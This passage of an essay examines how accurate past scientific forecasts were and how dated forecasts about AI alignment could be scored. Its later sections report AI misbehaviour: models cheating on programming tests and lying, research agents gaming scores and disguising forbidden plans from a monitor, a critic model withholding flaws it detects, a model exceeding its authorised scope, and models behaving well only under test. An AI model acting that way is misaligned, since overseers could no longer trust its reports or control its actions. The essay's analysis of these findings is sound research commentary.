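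The later record is no more representative. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, even though AI had a commercial boom in the 1980s, mostly in expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. So the claim that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within twenty years is wrong for at least those two decades.

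### What people repeat

People like to repeat forecasts that failed badly, and repetition often makes the failure look worse. Retellings drop the "may well" from Dostert's forecast and turn Papert's plan for a summer's work on vision into a promise to solve vision. People also repeat and distort forecasts that were too pessimistic, and two of the most popular examples are probably not genuine.

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of this. The most likely origin is a speech that his son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to IBM's shareholders in 1953 about the IBM 701, the model that translated Dostert's Russian sentences. He said that IBM had shown its plans to potential customers expecting orders for five machines, and had received orders for eighteen. His figure of five was a sales target for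 one model.

Charles Duell, the US Commissioner of Patents, is supposed to have said in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented", but as with Watson's remark, there is no record of it. The British humour magazine Punch printed the line as a joke at about that time, and in 1902 another magazine quoted Duell as saying that past inventions would look insignificant beside those of the new century. Neither Duell's supposed remark nor Watson's would be a date forecast even if it were genuine, and Watson's would be about demand rather than the difficulty of a scientific problem.

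Accurate forecasts attract much less attention than inaccurate ones. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in fifteen years. Its leaders announced in April 2003 that they had finished, apart from some gaps that other researchers closed by 2022. The slippage ratio was about 0.8, but people rarely remember the project for its schedule. Hardly anyone quotes Shannon's correct forecast from 1963 either, in which he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within "the next decade or two".

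Claims of impossibility that still stand are also easy to forget. The French Academy's 1775 decision about perpetual motion machines also covered attempts to trisect an angle, double a cube or square a circle with ruler and compass. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that the first two were impossible, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same for squaring the circle in 1882. The Academy has therefore been right about all four.

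### Which problems stay in view

Even if every forecaster spoke up and people remembered every forecast, the problems still open today would give a misleading picture. Suppose scientists start work on 100 problems at the same time. Each problem has the same small chance of being solved in any year, so the solution times follow an exponential distribution, with an average of 20 years. Every forecaster knows this average and predicts 20 years.

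The chance that a problem is still open after *t* years is exp(−*t*/20). After 60 years this is exp(−3), or about 0.05, so about five of the 100 problems are still open. Each of the five has already taken three times as long as the 20-year forecast. On average they will take another 20 years, bringing the total to four times the forecast. Someone who looked only at these five would conclude that scientists badly underestimate difficulty, even though every forecaster correctly predicted the average of 20 years.

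Leaving out the unsolved problems causes the opposite error:

| Years since the forecasts | Problems solved | Average time of the solved problems | Apparent slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 4.6 years | 0.23 |
| 20 | 63 | 8.4 years | 0.42 |
| 40 | 86 | 13.7 years | 0.69 |
| 60 | 95 | 16.9 years | 0.84 |

After ten years, the only problems with a known solution time are the ones that happened to be solved quickly. Judged on those problems alone, the same forecasters seem to have overestimated difficulty by a factor of more than four.

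This example shows that fusion alone proves little. If 20 years had been the correct average in 1955, the chance of still having no power plant after 71 years would be about 3%. That is unlikely for a problem chosen at random, but people cite fusion because it is unsolved. Such selection is less able to explain the errors of Simon and Newell, who made four predictions in one speech. If ten years had been the correct average for the chess forecast, the chance of it taking 39 years or more would have been only about 2%, and the theorem took nearly as long on the usual reading. Those forecasts were probably just bad, though people might not remember the speech if they had come true.

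In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) studied the error caused by leaving out events that have not happened yet. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance that each would happen by its deadline. When he scored only the outcomes known before all the deadlines had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had said.

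Lehmann then looked at 2,018 events on Metaculus. Only 35 had happened or otherwise been settled while their deadlines were still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. His remedy is to score a forecast only after its deadline, even if the event happens earlier.

Under this rule, the nine AI milestones that arrived early after the 2022 survey can't be counted yet, because hardly any of the survey's forecasts had had time to be late. But forecasters had also given probabilities for olympiad gold by the end of 2025 and predicted scores on MATH by June 2022. Those deadlines have passed, so these forecasts can be counted. There is therefore still evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests, though it is weaker than a simple count suggests.

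### How to count unsolved problems

Waiting for deadlines wastes information, since a problem that has stayed open for 60 years does tell us something. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, makes use of such censored cases. In the example of the 100 problems, the calculation is simple. Add up all the years of waiting, including 60 for each open problem, and divide by the number solved:

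(95 × 16.9 + 5 × 60) ÷ 95 ≈ 20 years

This recovers the true average. It gives the same answer after only ten years, when 61 problems are still open, although with a real sample it would be less precise.

That shortcut works only if the chance of a solution is the same every year. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, doesn't need this assumption. Suppose there are six forecasts. Scientists have solved four of the problems, with slippage ratios of 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 3. The other two are still open and have reached ratios of 1.5 and 4. Go through the ratios in order, and each time a problem is solved, multiply the share still unsolved by

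1 − (problems solved at this ratio ÷ problems still being followed)

| Slippage ratio | What happens | Problems being followed | Share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Solved | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 1.2 | Solved | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 1.5 | Still open; record ends | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | Solved | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 3 | Solved | 2 | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |
| 4 | Still open; record ends | 1 | 22% |

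The unsolved problem whose ratio has reached 1.5 counts in every step up to that point and then drops out, so no one has to guess when it will be solved. The share still unsolved first falls below half at a ratio of 2, so the estimated median is 2. Leaving out the open problems would give a median of 1.6, and treating them as solved today would give 1.75.

The method assumes that the problems whose records end early are otherwise like the rest. This assumption can easily fail for forecasts. By 2026, a five-year forecast from 1976 could have reached a ratio of 10, but a fifty-year forecast from that year could have reached only 1. If people make different errors when they look further ahead, combining short and long forecasts would distort the result. Analysing them separately would require many more cases.

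Lehmann also points out that survival analysis usually concerns a population, such as patients or machine parts, while forecasts can be about unrelated events. Slippage ratios put those events on a common scale, but fusion and machine translation still don't belong to one population. Statistical methods also can't recover forecasts that nobody wrote down.

### A fair sample

The best way to get a representative sample is to choose the sources before knowing which forecasts they contain. A researcher could take every issue of a few journals over a fixed period, or every proposal sent to one funding agency, and record each dated forecast about an unsolved problem. The list should include statements such as "not before 2000", which collectors tend to miss. Judges would set the resolution criteria before looking up the outcomes, and problems that are still unsolved would stay in the sample as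 censored cases.

A representative sample of forecasts from grant proposals would have to include rejected proposals, since funders may prefer applicants who promise quick results. If other fields resemble early AI, most journal papers don't mention timing, so even a complete search of journals would cover only the scientists who chose to name a date.

The sample would also need to be large. Suppose unbiased forecasters each name the date by which they think a problem has an even chance of being solved. In a sample of 100 independent forecasts, anywhere from 40 to 60 could easily be too early by chance. Ten forecasts about fusion are not independent, so the researcher would need forecasts about many different problems.

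Nobody seems to have published a study like this of scientists' forecasts about hard problems. Muehlhauser suggested comparing every edition of the major AI textbooks but did not do it. *2025 in AI predictions* marks public predictions true or false once their dates pass, which prevents people from forgetting the failures, but its compiler chose which predictions to include.

Surveys come closer to a representative sample than remembered forecasts do, because the organisers choose whom to ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The organisers checked whether some groups were more likely to take part. It is too early to judge the accuracy of most of these forecasts.

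An older survey can be scored now. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when each product on a list of hypothetical products would be prototyped and when it would go on sale. Because the list was fixed in advance, the survey should include dull forecasts as well as memorable ones.

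## How the verdict changes with the definition of success

Even with a fair sample of forecasts, judges would still have to decide when each problem was solved. Sometimes their choice hardly matters, as with Bhabha's forecast. It matters most when the forecast date falls after scientists pass a loose test but before they pass a strict one, because the forecast is then too late by the loose test and too early by the strict one.

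### Four completion dates for the human genome

Whether the Human Genome Project finished early, as people usually remember, depends on what counts as finishing. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the plan for its first five years by the National Institutes of Health and the U.S. Department of Energy, listed the "complete sequence of human DNA", about 3 billion letters, among the project's goals. The goal itself didn't specify how many errors or gaps were acceptable.

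The agencies expected the whole programme to take "at least fifteen years", so fifteen was a minimum rather than a central estimate, though they budgeted for about that long. The forecast also depended on sequencing becoming cheaper. At $2 to $5 a letter, the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, and the entire budget was about $3 billion. The agencies would therefore start large-scale sequencing only if the cost fell below 50 cents a letter. It did, and by November 2002 it was under 9 cents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

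The table counts from October 1990, when the plan's first year began.

| What counts as success | Date | Years taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft | June 2000 | 9.7 | 0.65 |
| "Finished" sequence | April 2003 | 12.5 | 0.83 |
| Gapless sequence without a Y chromosome | March 2022 | 31.5 | 2.1 |
| Gapless Y chromosome as well | August 2023 | 32.9 | 2.2 |

Counting in whole calendar years gives about 0.7, 0.9 and 2.1 for the first three.

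The draft of the human genome is the weakest candidate for success. It covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome but had about 150,000 gaps, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). The 2003 version covered 99% of that part and had fewer than 400 gaps. The institute called it "finished", a technical term that meant fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and no gaps except where existing technology could not reliably read the DNA.

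Most of the missing DNA was repetitive. Laboratories read DNA in pieces and join the pieces that overlap, but a piece shorter than a repeated stretch can fit in several places. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by combining two newer methods, one that reads about 20,000 letters at a time very accurately and one that reads more than 100,000 with more errors. They filled in the last 8% of the genome, adding nearly 200 million letters. The cells they used had no Y chromosome, so many of the same researchers sequenced one separately. They published it in August 2023, according to *More than the SRY*, an article about the chromosome's role in disease. The 2022 sequence still relies on a model in three repetitive regions, where Nurk and colleagues could not determine the order of the copies.

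So the forecast of "at least fifteen years" was wrong if the project ended in 2003, but literally true if it ended in 2022. The 2003 date seems fairer, because the project's leaders had said in 1998 that they would accept gaps nobody could close, provided the published sequence marked them, and most researchers wanted the genes. The gaps were also public knowledge. The day after the announcement, Powledge wrote in *Human genome project complete* that the sequence was "not completely complete, and perhaps never will be", though it was completed 19 years later.

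### Fusion gain at the target and at the wall

Fusion researchers measure gain by dividing the energy that fusion releases by the energy that goes in. The result depends on where they measure the input:

target gain = fusion energy ÷ energy delivered to the target or plasma

facility gain = fusion energy ÷ electricity drawn by the whole facility

For a laser machine such as the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the energy delivered is the laser light that reaches the target. For a tokamak, it is the power that heats the plasma. In his Belfer Center essay, Holdren uses a stricter version of facility gain that counts only the electricity a plant could generate from the fusion energy. He reserves the term "true energy breakeven" for a machine that could generate as much electricity as it draws.

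On 5 December 2022 NIF became the first controlled experiment to produce more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered. Kritcher (2023), who worked on the experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put the electricity used at more than 300 to 400 megajoules (MJ) and noted that there was still a "long way to go". NIF produced its record 8.6 MJ on 7 April 2025, according to the laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). Holdren estimates that this would yield at best 5 MJ of electricity, about an eightieth of the input, which implies an input of about 400 MJ. The table uses that input and his conversion rate for both experiments.

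| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy | 3.1 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Laser energy on target | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
| Target gain | 1.5 | 4.13 |
| Facility gain | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Electricity obtainable ÷ electricity drawn | 0.45% | 1.25% |

Both experiments therefore passed break-even at the target, but the better one would have to improve about 80-fold to break even on electricity. Victor Gilinsky, a physicist and former nuclear regulator, complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the US energy secretary had ignored the energy needed to make the laser beams when she presented the 2022 result as a step towards commercial fusion.

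The definition of success can change which machine is ahead. In its best result, in 2023, the Joint European Torus (JET) released about a third of the energy that heated its plasma, far below NIF's target gain of 4.13. But according to Holdren, JET is short of true break-even by a factor of about 70, slightly less than NIF is.

Facility gain partly reflects how inefficient NIF's lasers are. Less than 1% of the electricity reaches the target as light, and the laboratory built the machine mainly to check simulations of nuclear weapons. With lasers that were 10% efficient, the 2025 experiment would have used about 21 MJ of electricity and could have generated about a quarter of that. So target gain is the better measure for a forecast about the physics, and the electricity ratio is better for a forecast about power plants. A power plant would also need to fire about ten times a second, whereas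 Holdren says NIF is lucky to manage two shots a day.

The word "ignition" has caused a similar dispute. Under the 1955 Lawson criterion, a plasma ignites when fusion heats it faster than it loses energy. In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences committee instead defined ignition as a target gain above 1, and the Department of Energy adopted that definition. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) point out in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that NIF met the Lawson criterion in August 2021 but not the committee's definition. Its yield was about 70% of what the committee's definition required.

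Cartlidge (2022) reported in *National Ignition Facility’s laser-fusion milestone ignites debate* that the laboratory's attempts to repeat the result had produced at most about half as much energy. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of its fusion programme, still insisted that NIF had achieved ignition and called break-even "the next public relations event".

The dispute over the definition hardly changes how far NIF missed its own target date. The facility started up in 2009 and aimed for ignition by 2012. By the physicists' definition, ignition took about four times as long as planned, and by the department's, about four and a half times as long.

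### Chess, conversation and puzzles

Definitions matter more for machine intelligence, because researchers can't measure it directly and have to choose a substitute. Chess was one of the first. Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that a program that played well would force people either to accept that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept" of thinking. Most people restricted the concept when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

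Newell and Simon thought that a successful chess machine would reveal the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes not feel like playing. After an early version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

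In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years, a machine would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed. The character gave it an excuse for bad English and for not knowing things. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, reported a better test in 2025, in which interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes:

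| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, given the same instructions | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Turing's threshold corresponds to 30% in this table, so GPT-4.5 passed even without a character to play. His slippage ratio is 1.3 if the 2014 event counts and 1.5 if only the 2025 experiment does. But fooling an untrained person for five minutes is apparently not very hard, since ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements into questions, came within seven percentage points of passing.

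In a BBC discussion in 1952, Turing made a second forecast, saying it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance at a harder version with no questions barred. If the 2025 experiment met that description, a machine succeeded after 73 years and this forecast was too late. If the experiment counts for both forecasts, Turing underestimated the difficulty in 1950 and overestimated it two years later. If in 1952 he meant something harder than five minutes with an untrained interrogator, that forecast is still open.

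The non-profit ARC Prize released a more recent test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts an AI into small game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. The best of the leading models scored about 0.5% at release.

In September 2026 ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score used ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information the model has available during a long task. A forecast that an AI would score 90% by the end of 2026 would so far be right only on the second harness. The standard harness is better for comparing models,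 but the second may be closer to how OpenAI's customers use GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, meaning that scores could hardly go higher. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence, even though the test's name includes "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence.

### Moved goalposts or a better understanding

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling something intelligent once a machine can do it. On this view, critics change the standard because they don't want to admit they were wrong. The other explanation is that people can learn what a test measures by seeing a machine pass it. Nobody could be sure that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence until one did.

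The limitation carries more weight if someone pointed it out before the success, as ARC Prize did. In December 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on the first version of ARC Prize's test, the organization wrote that passing would not amount to general intelligence. It said AGI would have arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize therefore did not invent this position in response to Astra, although a forecaster would struggle to put a date on such a criterion.

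An early warning is stronger evidence if it comes from the people who designed the test or made the forecast than if it comes from other critics. Famous tests attract so many objections that at least one will usually look prescient. In 1981, for example, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up stored replies, without any intelligence.

A sceptic should also be able to name something that the test was supposed to guarantee but the successful machine can't do. Hofstadter could, because he had described in 1979 what a champion chess program would be like, and Deep Blue was nothing like it. A sceptic has probably moved the goalposts if they say only that the machine doesn't really understand, without naming anything it gets wrong, or if most people would fail the new standard.

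The best protection is to agree on a stricter test in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did in 2002 for their bet on the Turing test. Under their rules, each judge gets two hours with each candidate, so Kapor can reject the five-minute experiment of 2025 without changing the agreed test.

A forecast can still be scored after people change their minds about what its test shows. A computer chess champion took about four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, whatever chess turned out to measure. Their belief that chess would reveal the core of human thought was a separate claim, and it was wrong. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 doesn't show how proteins fold, but its win still stands because the contest had always scored their final shapes.

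### Lowering the target

Scientists and companies can also make a target easier and then announce that they have met it. The Human Genome Project did this to some extent. In 1990 its goal was the complete sequence, and in 1998 it was the complete sequence apart from gaps that nobody could close. But the National Human Genome Research Institute's 2003 table of goals gave the target as 95% of the gene-containing part. The project had sequenced 99% of that part, but only about 92% of all the DNA. The announcement was headlined "All Goals Achieved", though its text explained most of this.

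Hurricane's claim about ignition is harder to judge. The Lawson criterion was decades old, so he did not invent a definition to suit the result. But the department had adopted a different definition, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *At the Threshold of Ignition* (2022) had used the department's definition when it reported the August 2021 result. Hurricane's definition may well be better physics, but a forecast of ignition made under the department's definition should still be judged against the December 2022 date.

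A lowered target is hardest to notice when the wording stays the same. Microsoft based its claim of human parity in translation on scores for single sentences, but many readers probably assumed it covered whole documents. Campaigns against infectious diseases avoid some of this confusion by distinguishing elimination from eradication.

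## Dated forecasts about AI alignment

Hardly anyone has published a date by which they expect researchers to solve AI alignment. The best-known dates, OpenAI's target of four years from 2023 and Anthropic's of 2027, are goals, not forecasts. Prediction sites have numerical forecasts, but many are about what OpenAI or a group of experts will say, which is easier to check than whether a problem is solved.

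### OpenAI's four years

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they aimed to solve the "core technical challenges" in four years, by July 2027. They called this goal incredibly ambitious and said they might not succeed. They said they were optimistic but gave no probability of success.

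OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it on a huge scale to align more powerful systems step by step. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work.

In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike explained that the plan depended on alignment research being easier to check than to do. If one AI writes some code and another points out a bug, a person only has to confirm that the bug is there. Researchers can plant flaws in good answers to test whether the second AI reports everything it notices. If it can pick out the flawed answer 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 60% of its written critiques, it is failing to report problems it can detect. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that training might produce critiques that only sound right to people. Leike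 agreed that this was an important concern and hoped experiments would show how serious it was.

OpenAI also gave part of a resolution criterion in a footnote. Solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community". OpenAI didn't say how many people had to be convinced, or how anyone would determine whether they were. Researchers could also be convinced that the problem was solved when it wasn't.

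The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Quartz reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and would move its work to other research groups. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power. OpenAI had said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute, so work toward the goal can continue without this one. But if OpenAI misses the date, people could blame a lack of resources as well as the difficulty of the problem, as they do with fusion.

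### Anthropic's goal and Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made two forecasts about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or by 2030–2035.

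The second statement is a forecast, and its date is three to eight years later than Anthropic's 2027 goal. The gap may be partly because the forecast is about very advanced AI, which is a harder target. But if Anthropic misses its goal, that won't mean Amodei's forecast was too optimistic.

Neither statement has a criterion for deciding whether it came true. To know whether a tool detects most of a model's problems, researchers would need another way to find the ones it misses. Amodei describes an experiment that could be adapted into a test. One team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers could plant a hundred faults and count how many the tools find, but this would only cover faults that somebody had thought of.

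By 2025, Anthropic had found over 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts.

### What people are betting on

*Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) was posted on Metaculus the day OpenAI announced its goal of solving the core technical challenges of AI alignment. It asked whether the company would announce success by 30 June 2027. In June 2026, the 218 forecasters put the chance at 1%. The forecast should be easy to score, but the result may not show whether the problem has been solved, because OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work or another company could find a working one.

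Another question, Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, is about order rather than dates. It asks whether people will find a way to control advanced AI, by alignment or other means, before anyone creates "weakly general" AI. The median forecast is 1%. It was 10% in April 2022 for what seems to be the same question, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a contest essay. The essay explains that the answer is "no" even if the solution comes after the first general AI but before a superintelligent one, which might still be soon enough. Metaculus forecasters also expect weakly general AI by 2028, so the 1% partly reflects how little time they think is left.

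In *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), Metaculus asks forecasters what share of experts will consider the techniques available then sufficient, which is the closest match to OpenAI's footnote. The median forecast fell from 41% in September 2025 to 20% in June 2026. Only 37 people had answered by then, so a few new forecasts could have caused much of the drop.

Two markets on Manifold, a prediction market site, have closed. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* left the decision to Yudkowsky, who is well known for thinking alignment extremely hard. When a trader asked whether the "core technical challenges" were the ones OpenAI saw or the ones Yudkowsky saw, the market's creator chose Yudkowsky's. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* required a breakthrough about as important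 for alignment as the transformer was for deep learning, such as predicting from a model's weights alone how its goals would go wrong in unfamiliar situations. The creator of that market considered the criterion so subjective that they promised not to bet.

Both markets would also resolve "no" if the team dissolved, and both did within days of the team's dissolution in May 2024. They are closer to censored cases than to failed forecasts, because the team stopped work three years before its deadline.

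| Statement | Kind | Due | What would settle it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: core challenges solved | Goal | July 2027 | Convincing researchers, by no stated method | Open; team disbanded |
| Amodei: interpretability detects most problems | Goal | "By 2027" | No stated test | Open |
| Amodei: reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI | Forecast | 2030–2035 | No stated test | Open |
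| Metaculus: OpenAI announces success | Forecast: 1% chance | June 2027 | An announcement | Open |
| Metaculus: control before weakly general AI | Forecast: 1% chance | No date | Which comes first | Open |
| Metaculus: experts satisfied with techniques | Forecast: 20% of experts | 2029 | A survey | Open |
| Manifold: success according to Yudkowsky | Market | July 2027 | Yudkowsky's opinion | Resolved "no" in 2024 |
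| Manifold: significant breakthrough | Market | End of 2026 | The creator's judgement | Resolved "no" in 2024 |

Someone could still test OpenAI's goal properly by choosing a list of researchers now and asking them in July 2027 whether they are convinced.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys have asked AI researchers how hard alignment is, but not when anyone will solve it. In the October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, respondents read a description of the problem based on an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. About 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other AI problems.

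"Harder than other problems in AI" could mean five years or fifty. Many respondents also may not have thought much about alignment. When Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is a basic idea in alignment research that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

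Leike told AXRP that the lack of consensus on what good alignment research looks like was good evidence that the problem was hard, though also a sign that the field was young.

### Is alignment getting easier?

In January 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Companies had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Some researchers had feared that this would teach models to pursue goals of their own and hide them. The first models trained this way did have worrying faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, for example, and OpenAI's o3 often lied.

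The optimists' main evidence is that newer models behave better. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models were more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But he thought the improvement was too small to match the higher stakes. If a new model is half as likely to cause harm on each task, but people give it four times as many tasks, it will cause harm twice as often.

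Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, also thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers have mostly dealt with bad behaviour they could easily detect and train away. He would expect them to succeed if that were the whole problem, but he is more worried about systems whose work people can't check, and about training on long tasks that might reward a model for gaining power. Critics reply that current models are already some evidence about the hard part, since they became quite intelligent without becoming the ruthless optimisers many alignment researchers had expected.

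Leike and Hubinger agree on much about today's models. They differ more on how much we can learn from those models about systems smarter than people, and no one has such a system to test.

Other researchers doubt that there is enough time to solve the problem, however hard it is. Amodei thought in 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before the date he forecast for interpretability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has forecast that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% if there were political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety.

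### Ten failures that agents could reduce

Automated research could in effect give people more time if AI systems can do years of alignment work in weeks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August by researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley, is the best evidence that they can do any such work. The researchers chose ten known failures, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, devised training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could see one another's results.

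The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, which penalises a method that neglects one of them. Closing 50%, 50% and 4% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of about 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%.

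For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven in an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

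The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. These figures exclude any cheating the monitor missed.

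A further experiment was closer to OpenAI's 2023 plan, because a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

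These results don't show that agents could solve the long-term problem, because the researchers chose failures they could measure. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research is hard to supervise. People will know if agents fail to find a solution, but if the agents produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, people will wrongly believe they have succeeded. Adding more agents to check the work may not help much. If five checkers each independently miss an error 20% of the time, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could miss it 20% of the time.

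Harder failures may also take longer to study. Some may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so agents could not try hundreds of fixes in a weekend. Chen and colleagues think alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that, a month after Chen and colleagues published their results, a leading company could not yet make its newest model reliable enough to release.

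This result is much weaker evidence about how long alignment will take. OpenAI might fix this fault in a few months, just as developers reduced some of the faults of earlier models. The tests also caught the problem, whereas Hubinger and Bowkis worry most about problems that tests would miss. Passing the tests would not have shown much either, since a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

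## How past errors could correct an alignment forecast

Nearly all published forecasts about AI alignment are still unresolved, so nobody can use their errors to correct a new one. Any correction has to come from past forecasts about other problems, and its size depends heavily on which problems someone thinks alignment resembles.

### Past problems that resemble alignment

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP. Inventors improved the steam engine largely by trial and error. NASA reached the moon about eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, at enormous expense but with well-understood physics. P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science, has been unsolved since 1971. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that alignment could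 easily be as hard as Apollo, though he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

To correct a date, though, one needs problems that share whatever made past forecasts wrong.

| Past problem | How alignment resembles it | How it differs | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Researchers may find some obstacles only after overcoming others | Instruments show how close a plasma is to break-even | over 3.5 |
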